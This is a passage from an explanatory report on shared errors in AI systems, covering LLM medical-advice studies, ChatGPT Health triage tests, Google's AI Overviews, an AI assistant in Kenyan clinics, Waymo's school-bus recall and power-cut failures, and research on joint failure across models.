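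Training can help in some tasks. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step in 84% of breast-imaging readings when an AI's risk estimate was correct and 67% when it was wrong. The decline occurred among junior trainees, not advanced ones. But doubting a recommendation may not be enough to stop clinicians from accepting it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported trusting wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied mainly on their own judgement.

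### When a human check breaks up a shared error

Suppose a model misses all 100 patients with a particular condition. If each patient's clinician independently has a 90% chance of noticing it, about ten patients remain undiagnosed. Those ten misses are separate mistakes by individual clinicians, though the patients all have the same condition. But if the clinicians all wait for an alert, or all rely on the same misleading test, nearly all 100 patients may go undiagnosed.

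The Michigan figures fall between these two cases. Clinicians gave timely treatment to 60% of the patients the model missed, which greatly reduced the number at risk. But they gave it to 78% of the patients the model flagged, so late treatment was nearly twice as common among the missed patients (40% against 22%), who most needed clinicians to catch the sepsis themselves. Some cases of sepsis are probably hard for both doctors and software to recognise. The model also took clinicians' orders into account, which made it more likely to flag patients whose doctors had already acted.

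Clinicians check software most effectively when they have evidence it lacks and form their own opinion before they see its output. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends that clinicians make this first assessment and practice on deliberately wrong recommendations. Showing clinicians the reasons for an output is less reliable. The review cites a randomized experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy.

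Clinicians can catch sepsis that an alert system misses because the patient looks ill. A GP had no such clue that a heart-risk score of 9% should have been 11%. A doctor treating one patient also could not have known that Epic's model was missing two-thirds of sepsis cases. The Michigan researchers found this only by comparing the model's scores with the records of thousands of patients.

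## Medical advice from chatbots and search summaries

A sepsis alert goes to a nurse or doctor who can examine the patient, but chatbots and AI search summaries give medical advice to people at home, usually with no clinician to check it. These tools use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write answers. Doctors consult LLMs too, and *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) cites surveys in which two-thirds of American physicians used them and one in five routinely asked them for a second opinion.

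### How specialists graded AI advice for harm

Wu and colleagues built a test to measure how severe the errors in such advice could be. They started with 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care, each containing a primary care doctor's question about a patient and a specialist's reply. Three physicians sampled these and chose 149 detailed and clinically significant cases. They changed details such as exact ages and test results to protect patients' privacy. Specialists approved the final 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties.

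The researchers then asked eight LLMs for good and bad suggestions on every case. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 meant that recommending the action could do severe harm, and 9 meant that omitting it could. Ratings of 2 and 8 meant moderate harm, 3 and 7 mild harm, and 4 to 6 covered actions of uncertain value. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

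In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted dangerously to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a slower infusion with protective drugs, which risked a worse reaction.

Among severe errors, harmful recommendations like that one were less common than omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Omissions made up 77% of severe errors in the first version of the study, from December 2025. A program that picked actions at random would also have made mostly omissions (64% of its severe errors), so part of the imbalance comes from the list of actions.

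That version tested 31 models. The best made at least one potentially severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. A 2026 version tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, and commercial clinical tools that search medical articles and guidelines before they answer. Their rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools did better as a group than the general-purpose models.

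The drop in the lowest rate, from 9% to 2.9%, may not be due only to better models, because the cases or the scoring must also have changed between versions. Both versions include an imaginary adviser that always recommends doing nothing, and its rate rose from about 29% to 37% even though its advice stayed the same. In both versions, every model put fewer patients at risk of severe harm than doing nothing would have. But the weakest models in the first version made more severe errors than doing nothing, about 40 across the 100 cases compared with 29.

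None of these percentages estimates how often patients come to harm. The researchers chose cases in which advice mattered, and they assumed that a doctor would treat the answer as a complete plan, though a doctor might order a missing test anyway. Their grading software also often counted advice as omitted when an answer implied it but did not state it. Wu and colleagues warn, however, that an incomplete answer from a trusted source looks like a complete one.

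### Doctors with and without AI help

Doctors also made errors on these cases. For the first version, ten internal medicine specialists answered 30 of the cases using internet searches and medical references but no AI. They scored 9.7 percentage points lower than the strongest model on a measure of safety and 19.2 points higher than the weakest models.

The 2026 version added a randomized experiment with 101 physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. They had ordinary references for two, a GPT-5.4 chat window for two, and any resources they liked for the other two. The scoring gave a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one. AI assistance improved the physicians' scores, but many hardly used it. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out the model's good recommendations.

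If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they or the model did alone. The physicians and the model therefore missed partly different things, which is necessary for a human check to be useful.

### ChatGPT Health and two kinds of emergency

People without medical training are less likely to notice that an answer leaves out something critical. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. The following month, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported how well the chatbot judged how urgent a patient's condition was.

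The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other also with test results and vital signs. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of insurance. With 16 variations of each of the 60 descriptions, they collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department immediately. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers.

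ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the New York hospital system where most of the researchers work, described this as more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. But all 64 responses concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The counts below follow from the published results:

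| Urgency rated too low | Symptoms only | With test results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 32 |

The error rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. It was zero in another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Adding those to the 64 would reduce the overall rate from 52% to 17% without any change to the software, so the 52% is a poor guide to emergencies in general.

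The asthma result is close to a shared error, because nearly every patient who described that attack would have received the same dangerous advice. ChatGPT Health's explanations mentioned the rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but it still recommended waiting a day or two. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the trouble arose in complicated cases with an "element of time". A patient having an asthma attack may be able to speak in full sentences at first but not a few hours later.

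ChatGPT Health also overstated the urgency of minor complaints in 83 of 128 responses. Most of these recommended a routine appointment and none recommended an emergency department, so the likely harm was lost time and money.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that patients are meant to answer the tool's follow-up questions and that only a limited number of users had access to it. Mount Sinai's release reported about 40 million daily users, but that matches OpenAI's figure for everyone who asks ChatGPT about health, so far fewer people probably used ChatGPT Health itself.

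### Whether the answer format caused the errors

Ramaswamy and colleagues required each answer to be a single letter from A to D and ruled out clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these restrictions affected the results. It used other models, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the researchers' region.

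Their first experiment supported OpenAI. Given an asthma case that the researchers had written themselves, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the letter-choice trials and in all 25 of the free-answer trials. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The second experiment used the original cases and gave the opposite result. In the original format, 17% of six models' responses to the four emergency descriptions recommended care that was not urgent enough. The figure was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely. All of the free answers rated not urgent enough recommended same-day care, which the graders had to place in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many free answers also made the advice depend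 on something the patient should check or report, so a real conversation might have ended differently.

OpenAI was right that the format can change the result, but free-form answers did not reliably make the advice safer. Advice to seek care the same day could be adequate for a patient who sees a doctor within the hour but fatal for one who waits until evening.

A later study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, July 2026), used ordinary questions and free-form answers from the start. It put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 50 questions that described emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Across all 150 questions,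 3.3%, 6.0% and 10.0% of their answers, respectively, contained a major safety error. An earlier evaluation led by physicians, cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), found a similar rate of unsafe chatbot answers to real patients' questions, at 5% to 13%.

### Google's advice on pancreatic cancer

On 2 January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results (Patient Safety Learning, 2026). One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts told the Guardian that this was the exact opposite of the right advice and might increase the risk of death (Stuff, 2026).

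Pancreatic cancer makes food harder to digest, and patients often lose weight and need the calories. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect", according to Search Engine Journal. She warned that following it could reduce a patient's chances of being well enough for treatment.

The wrong triage advice depended on details of each patient's condition, but this summary was wrong as general advice to everyone with the disease. Google replied that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful, and that many of the Guardian's examples came from incomplete screenshots. But even if only one summary in 10,000 were wrong, it could reach a large share of the patients with a particular disease.

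Stuff reported that Google later switched off AI Overviews for certain medical searches. The change could protect people who searched afterwards, but not those who had already read bad advice. TPP could send GPs a list of patients with wrong heart-risk scores, but no doctor had a list of patients who had read a search summary.

The number of people who see wrong advice can also be far larger than the number it harms. In an invented example, 4,000 patients see the summary and 400 of them cut down on fat. Dietitians correct 300 of those, and ten of the remaining 100 become too weak for treatment. Nobody appears to have published real figures for any of these steps. The triage tests don't provide them either, because their patients were imaginary and nobody acted on the answers.

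### How often a wrong answer repeats

A search engine can store a summary and show it to everyone who enters the same query, so an error may recur almost word for word. Chatbot answers vary more because an LLM selects each piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations, which depend on the wording of the question and the conversation so far.

Xiao and colleagues measured this variation by asking all 150 questions twice, in separate conversations several days apart. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is an estimate based on them.

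| Model | First answers that were acceptable | Pairs of answers that were consistent | Chance of an unacceptable second answer after an unacceptable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 94.0% | about 75% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 89.3% | about 71% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 84.7% | about 71% |

For every 100 questions, ChatGPT-5.5 gave 12 unacceptable first answers and six inconsistent pairs of answers. If the inconsistent pairs were those with exactly one acceptable answer, and the model did equally well in both rounds, then three of the 12 errors disappeared on the second attempt and nine (75%) recurred. Independent errors would have recurred only 12% of the time. Under these assumptions, the error correlation, as defined earlier, would be about 0.7.

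Random variation therefore seems to remove only about a quarter of the errors when someone repeats a question word for word. Real patients use different words and have different histories. Wu and colleagues wrote ten variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated past illness. Results for variants of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. A model's worst answer became worse as the researchers tried more variants, and more so for general-purpose models than for the clinical tools.

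Irrelevant details sometimes changed ChatGPT Health's responses substantially. In one scenario, a man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis helpline banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal blood results. In borderline cases, the share of responses with a changed urgency rating rose from 3% to 13% when a friend or relative said the symptoms were minor, though most of the new ratings were still medically acceptable.

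This sensitivity makes shared errors harder to find. Of the 16 variations of the asthma case without test results, 15 produced advice that rated the urgency too low. A tester who tried only the remaining one, which produced the right advice, would have found no fault. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of triage tools for patients, points out that consistency does not guarantee safety either. A chatbot could underrate the same emergency every time.

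### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence that an LLM can reduce errors in ordinary care comes from a study of 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan social enterprise (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide the care.

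Penda gave half of its clinicians a program called AI Consult, which sent their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at key points in a visit. A green mark meant the model had found no problem, a yellow one offered optional advice, and a red one required the clinician to read a warning before continuing. The clinician still made every decision. Penda encouraged clinicians to use the program, which it had adjusted after early versions produced too many red warnings about gaps in patients' histories.

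Independent physicians then looked for errors in the records of visits with and without the program:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits for each error prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that errors were common without the program. One fewer diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits is a reduction of 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% relative reduction, about 35% of visits without the program had a diagnostic error. The same calculation gives about 55% for treatment errors. An assistant may have less to correct in clinics where errors are rarer.

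It is less certain that patients were better off. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly 24,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference this small, and this one had fewer than 40,000 visits in total, so the result neither establishes a benefit nor rules one out. Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care, because the physicians judged written records and AI Consult prompted clinicians to fill gaps in them.

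Penda's patient safety reports contained no case where AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. But they could easily miss a case where a green mark reassured a clinician who had overlooked something. Omissions of that kind were the main source of severe errors in the Stanford cases.

OpenAI had a direct interest in the outcome because it made the underlying model and employed seven of the study's 18 authors. Penda, which developed AI Consult, employed ten. Independent physicians judged the visits, which reduces this concern, but a trial by researchers without a stake in the product would be more convincing.

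### What people would otherwise have consulted

Penda's patients saw a clinician whether or not the program was running, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night may have no clinician to ask. About 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Other options at night include doing an ordinary web search, asking a relative, going to the emergency department and waiting until morning.

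Whether a chatbot does net harm depends on what patients would have done without it. If the error rate in Ramaswamy and colleagues' asthma cases held for 1,000 real patients with similar attacks, ChatGPT Health would send 125 to hospital and advise 875 to wait. If they all obeyed, it would do net harm whenever more than 125 of them would have gone to hospital on their own. The same software recognised every stroke in the test, so it could help stroke patients who would otherwise have waited.

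Real patients may do worse than the imaginary ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which members of the public left out symptoms and misapplied advice even when it was correct. People can make the same mistakes with alternatives such as a website or a telephone helpline.

Older symptom checkers, which ask a series of set questions, were once the safer choice. In 2023 *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* compared two of them, Ada and WebMD, with ChatGPT on the cases of 37 emergency patients. Ada gave unsafe advice for 14% of the patients, WebMD for 19%, ChatGPT 3.5 for 41% and ChatGPT 4.0 for 22%. ChatGPT 4.0 gave unsafe advice for only one more patient than WebMD and three more than Ada, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

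The comparison is less favourable to AI for the pancreatic cancer summary. Google placed the summary above its ordinary search results, which probably included pages from hospitals and cancer charities. A patient who read only the summary could have found better advice further down the same screen.

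## Driverless cars that share one software version

A driverless car acts on its own software's decisions, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's advice. One wrong decision can kill, though a single car usually endangers only a few people at a time. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,000 driverless cars in American cities. In autumn 2025, an update gave every car in its fleet the same dangerous fault. Even so, Waymo's cars appear to injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

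### How an update sent cars past school buses

While children get on or off, American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm, and other drivers must wait. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Georgia. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 similar incidents. According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the district wrote that one car went by "while the student was still in the road".

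Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and moved the car on. The feature had not caused this before the change.

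All 3,067 cars had the fault, but it showed only when a car met a stopped bus in certain circumstances. The first known case of a car passing a stopped bus because of the fault happened on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Waymo finished the correction eight weeks after the first known case, whereas some errors in the British heart-risk calculator lasted seven years.

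### What the recall did

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car had received the correction. A software recall is the same formal declaration of a safety defect as a recall for a faulty airbag, but the remedy is an update, whereas an airbag repair usually requires a trip to a garage. Waymo owned all the affected cars, so it had no customers to notify. The filing did not change how the cars drove, but it created a public description of the fault and the remedy against which NHTSA could judge later incidents.

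The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop its cars while school buses were running, and the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Stopping the cars during those hours would have prevented them from improperly passing buses, whatever the cause.

### Why passes continued after the update

The district reported five more passes in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction, but that cannot explain the passes in January 2026, when every car had it.

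The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one of these incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to one of the company's remote assistants, who advise the cars when the software is uncertain. The query was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four human drivers had already passed the same bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo.

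In this case the car had stopped correctly, but the person checking from Michigan gave the wrong answer. An update that removed the August fault could not have prevented that. There may be other causes too. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. At least one of them probably happened before the faulty release. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo also met with the Austin district to review data on buses' light patterns.

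Testing cannot easily show that a rare fault is gone. Suppose the updated cars meet 1,000 stopped buses and pass none. By a statistical rule of thumb, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with seeing no failures is three divided by the number of trials, or 0.3% here. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. At 3,000 a week, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean nine passes every week. An update can also introduce a new fault, as the August release did.

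In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the cars. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025 but has not published the total. The fault had been widespread in the cars for only about two months before the correction, and NHTSA had nearly a year afterwards to find more incidents, so the larger number after the update does not mean the update made the cars worse.

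Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known case.

Waymo also claims that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, and noted that people in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. At that rate, they would have committed about 5,000 in the first half of the school year, when Waymo's cars committed about two dozen. Waymo's cars did better only if they made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and the company has not published that share.

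### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they should cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5 p.m. requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer, and some cars waited at junctions.

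Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If each takes one minute per request, they can handle 70 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, there would be hardly any queue. At 100, the queue would grow by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and the last would face a wait of more than four minutes. Stopped cars then block others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and suggested that this is hard to untangle if the system treats each car as independent.

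Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though ordinary congestion caused some of these. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and someone retrieved it after the remaining 60 or so. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed the next day.

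The harm was mostly delay, but some delays were more than trivial. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of her cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves. It is unclear whether the delays made any emergency worse.

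Waymo now marks areas without power so that cars there request fewer human checks, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an alarm. The company had introduced these checks out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Marking areas without power also doesn't address other kinds of emergency. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody reported an injury.

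### A shared fault and a common trigger

Every car had the same school-bus fault, but the cars met the conditions that triggered it at different times. They passed school buses on different streets over several weeks. Any of these passes could have killed a child, but none made the next more dangerous, and the early ones gave engineers a chance to prevent later ones.

The power cut was a common trigger that reached hundreds of cars within hours, and the cars' errors that evening were highly correlated. Engineers had almost no time to learn from the first failures. A fire engine can usually get around one stopped car, but dozens can also block its alternative routes, so the harm can grow faster than the number of cars.

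A common trigger can affect human drivers too. The dark signals held up traffic across San Francisco, and police had to direct it by hand. Unlike human drivers, though, the driverless cars all depended on the same 70 people for permission to cross.

### How Waymo's crash record compares with human drivers'

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided. The other figures below are calculated from these.

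| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 55 (95%) |
| Any injury | about 1,025 | about 185 | 841 (82%) |
| Any airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 357 (82%) |

The human figures are a benchmark, an estimate of what average drivers would have done over the same distance in the same areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that Waymo starts with police crash reports and local mileage. Waymo then applies a 32% correction to injury crashes because people don't report all of them to the police, while Waymo must report its own to NHTSA. Without that correction, Waymo would still have had roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Both the Waymo and human figures include crashes that were another driver's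 fault.

The serious-injury figure is imprecise because it depends on about three crashes. A fleet with the same underlying risk could by chance have had one or eight, though even eight would be 86% fewer than expected.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that IIHS researchers read 736 federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. They then compared about 50 million Waymo miles, driven between 2021 and 2024, with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. Waymo had 1.28 crashes that a driver would probably report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for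 human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Its results for all crashes varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS accepts that Waymo's cars are safer on a limited scale. But its president, David Harkey, said that current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

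*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Some critics told Infobae that comparing expensive new cars with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mainly shows the value of automatic braking. The study provides good evidence against this, because the reduction was still 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars.

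Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall safety figures can hide unusual failures and minor incidents. The events of late 2025 support him, because crash rates don't count cars that block a fire engine or pass a school bus without hitting anyone.

Crash counts also leave out much of the difference in severity between crashes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

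### Why the death rate is still uncertain

Fatal crashes are much rarer than serious injuries, and Clubic reports that Waymo has not driven far enough for them to be analysed separately. Suppose human drivers would have one fatal crash per 100 million miles on the same streets, which is close to the national average. Over 271 million miles, they would average 2.7 fatal crashes. An equally dangerous driverless fleet would have a 7% chance of having none, and a fleet ten times safer would have a 24% chance of at least one. A count of zero or one is therefore weak evidence of the true rate.

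Even a billion miles would provide limited evidence of whether a fleet has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would have about ten fatal crashes and a fleet with half the risk would have about five, but chance could easily make the fleet's count as low as one or as high as nine. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would take more than three and a half years to reach a billion.

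The software would also change many times before then. At the same pace, a version in use for two months would cover about 33 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have an average of about seven serious-injury crashes and a third of a fatal crash. Waymo could notice if a version caused far more serious injuries than human drivers, but it could not measure that version's death rate. Its long record is an average over many versions, most of which are no longer in use.

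### Whether a safer average is enough

Shared errors do not by themselves make a fleet more dangerous. Suppose one software fault had caused all three of Waymo's serious crashes. There would still have been 55 fewer than expected from human drivers, whose mistakes are mostly separate. Replacing the software with human drivers to make errors more independent would leave many more people badly hurt. Correcting the shared fault might also prevent further crashes.

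A good average safety record may not yet include the worst event. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo's record implies about 40 fewer serious crashes a year than with human drivers. If a faulty update caused serious crashes in 5% of 4,000 cars before anyone could stop them, those 200 crashes would cancel out five years of that benefit. If it caused serious crashes in half the fleet, it would cancel out 50 years.

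The fleet would therefore do less harm overall only if the smaller disaster happened less often than once in five years, or the larger one less often than once in 50. Waymo's public crash data begin in September 2020 and contain nothing like either. By the rule of thumb used above, almost six years without a disaster rule out only disasters that happen more often than about once every two years. Adding cars would not shorten the time needed to rule out rarer disasters, and it would increase both the yearly benefit and the size of the disaster.

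Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such a disaster is, and the San Francisco failure was much milder, partly because the cars stopped when their software's confidence was low. Koopman nevertheless argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

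Waymo can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few cars first. A fault that causes immediate crashes would then reach only those cars. A fault that appears only in unusual situations can still spread to more cars before it is noticed. With the school-bus fault, the first known case of a car passing a bus came after the release had reached most of the fleet.

Running different versions side by side could also help, but only if they have different weaknesses. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the resulting recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of the company's driving system.

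## Experiments on whether different models, and doctors, fail the same people

A patient misdiagnosed by one program can ask another program or a doctor, but a second opinion helps only if it is right when the first was wrong. Researchers have found that different models often fail the same people. The few comparable figures for doctors suggest that they do too.

### Measuring joint failure

Suppose two systems each give a wrong output to 10% of people. If their errors are independent, the second system fails 10% of the people the first one failed, so 1% of all people get a wrong output from both. If 5% get a wrong output from both instead, each system still has an error rate of 10%, but the second fails half of the people the first one failed.

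Joint failure is then five times as common as it would be with independent errors. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use this ratio as their measure:

**joint-failure ratio = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' error rates**

Independent errors would produce a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio means that failures fall on the same people more often. The error correlation in the variance formula is a different measure, which compares a single system's errors on different patients.

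The maximum ratio rises with accuracy. If two systems each fail 10% of people, they can jointly fail at most 10%, so their ratio cannot exceed 10. If each fails 1%, the limit is 100. Very accurate systems can therefore have a high ratio even if they jointly fail few people.

A high ratio also doesn't prove that the systems have anything in common. Suppose a quarter of patients have hard cases and the rest have easy ones, and each system fails on 34% of hard cases and 2% of easy ones. Each system's overall error rate is then 10%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both systems fail the same 2.9% of patients, a ratio of 2.9.

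### Shared training data and shared base models

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, leads to joint failure. For example, several banks might train their lending software on the same records.

The researchers used 1,000 German credit records and an American census survey of 3.6 million people. They trained models to predict different things about each person, such as whether the person had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of records or each learned from a separate sample of the same size. The researchers averaged the results over 25 trials.

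Sharing the records generally raised the joint-failure ratio, though sometimes the ratio was similar in both arrangements or higher with separate samples. The models' individual error rates were nearly the same either way, so testing each model on its own would not have revealed the difference. In the census data, failures were also more concentrated on particular individuals than on racial groups. An audit that compared only error rates by race could have missed people whom every model failed.

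Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on joint failure, which the researchers had expected it to increase. On a set of celebrity photographs, models trained from scratch had a higher ratio than models adapted from one foundation model. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch had learned quirks of those photographs, while the foundation model had learned from a much wider range of images. With text, the ratio was highest when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a final step for each task.

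### When three commercial systems judge the same case

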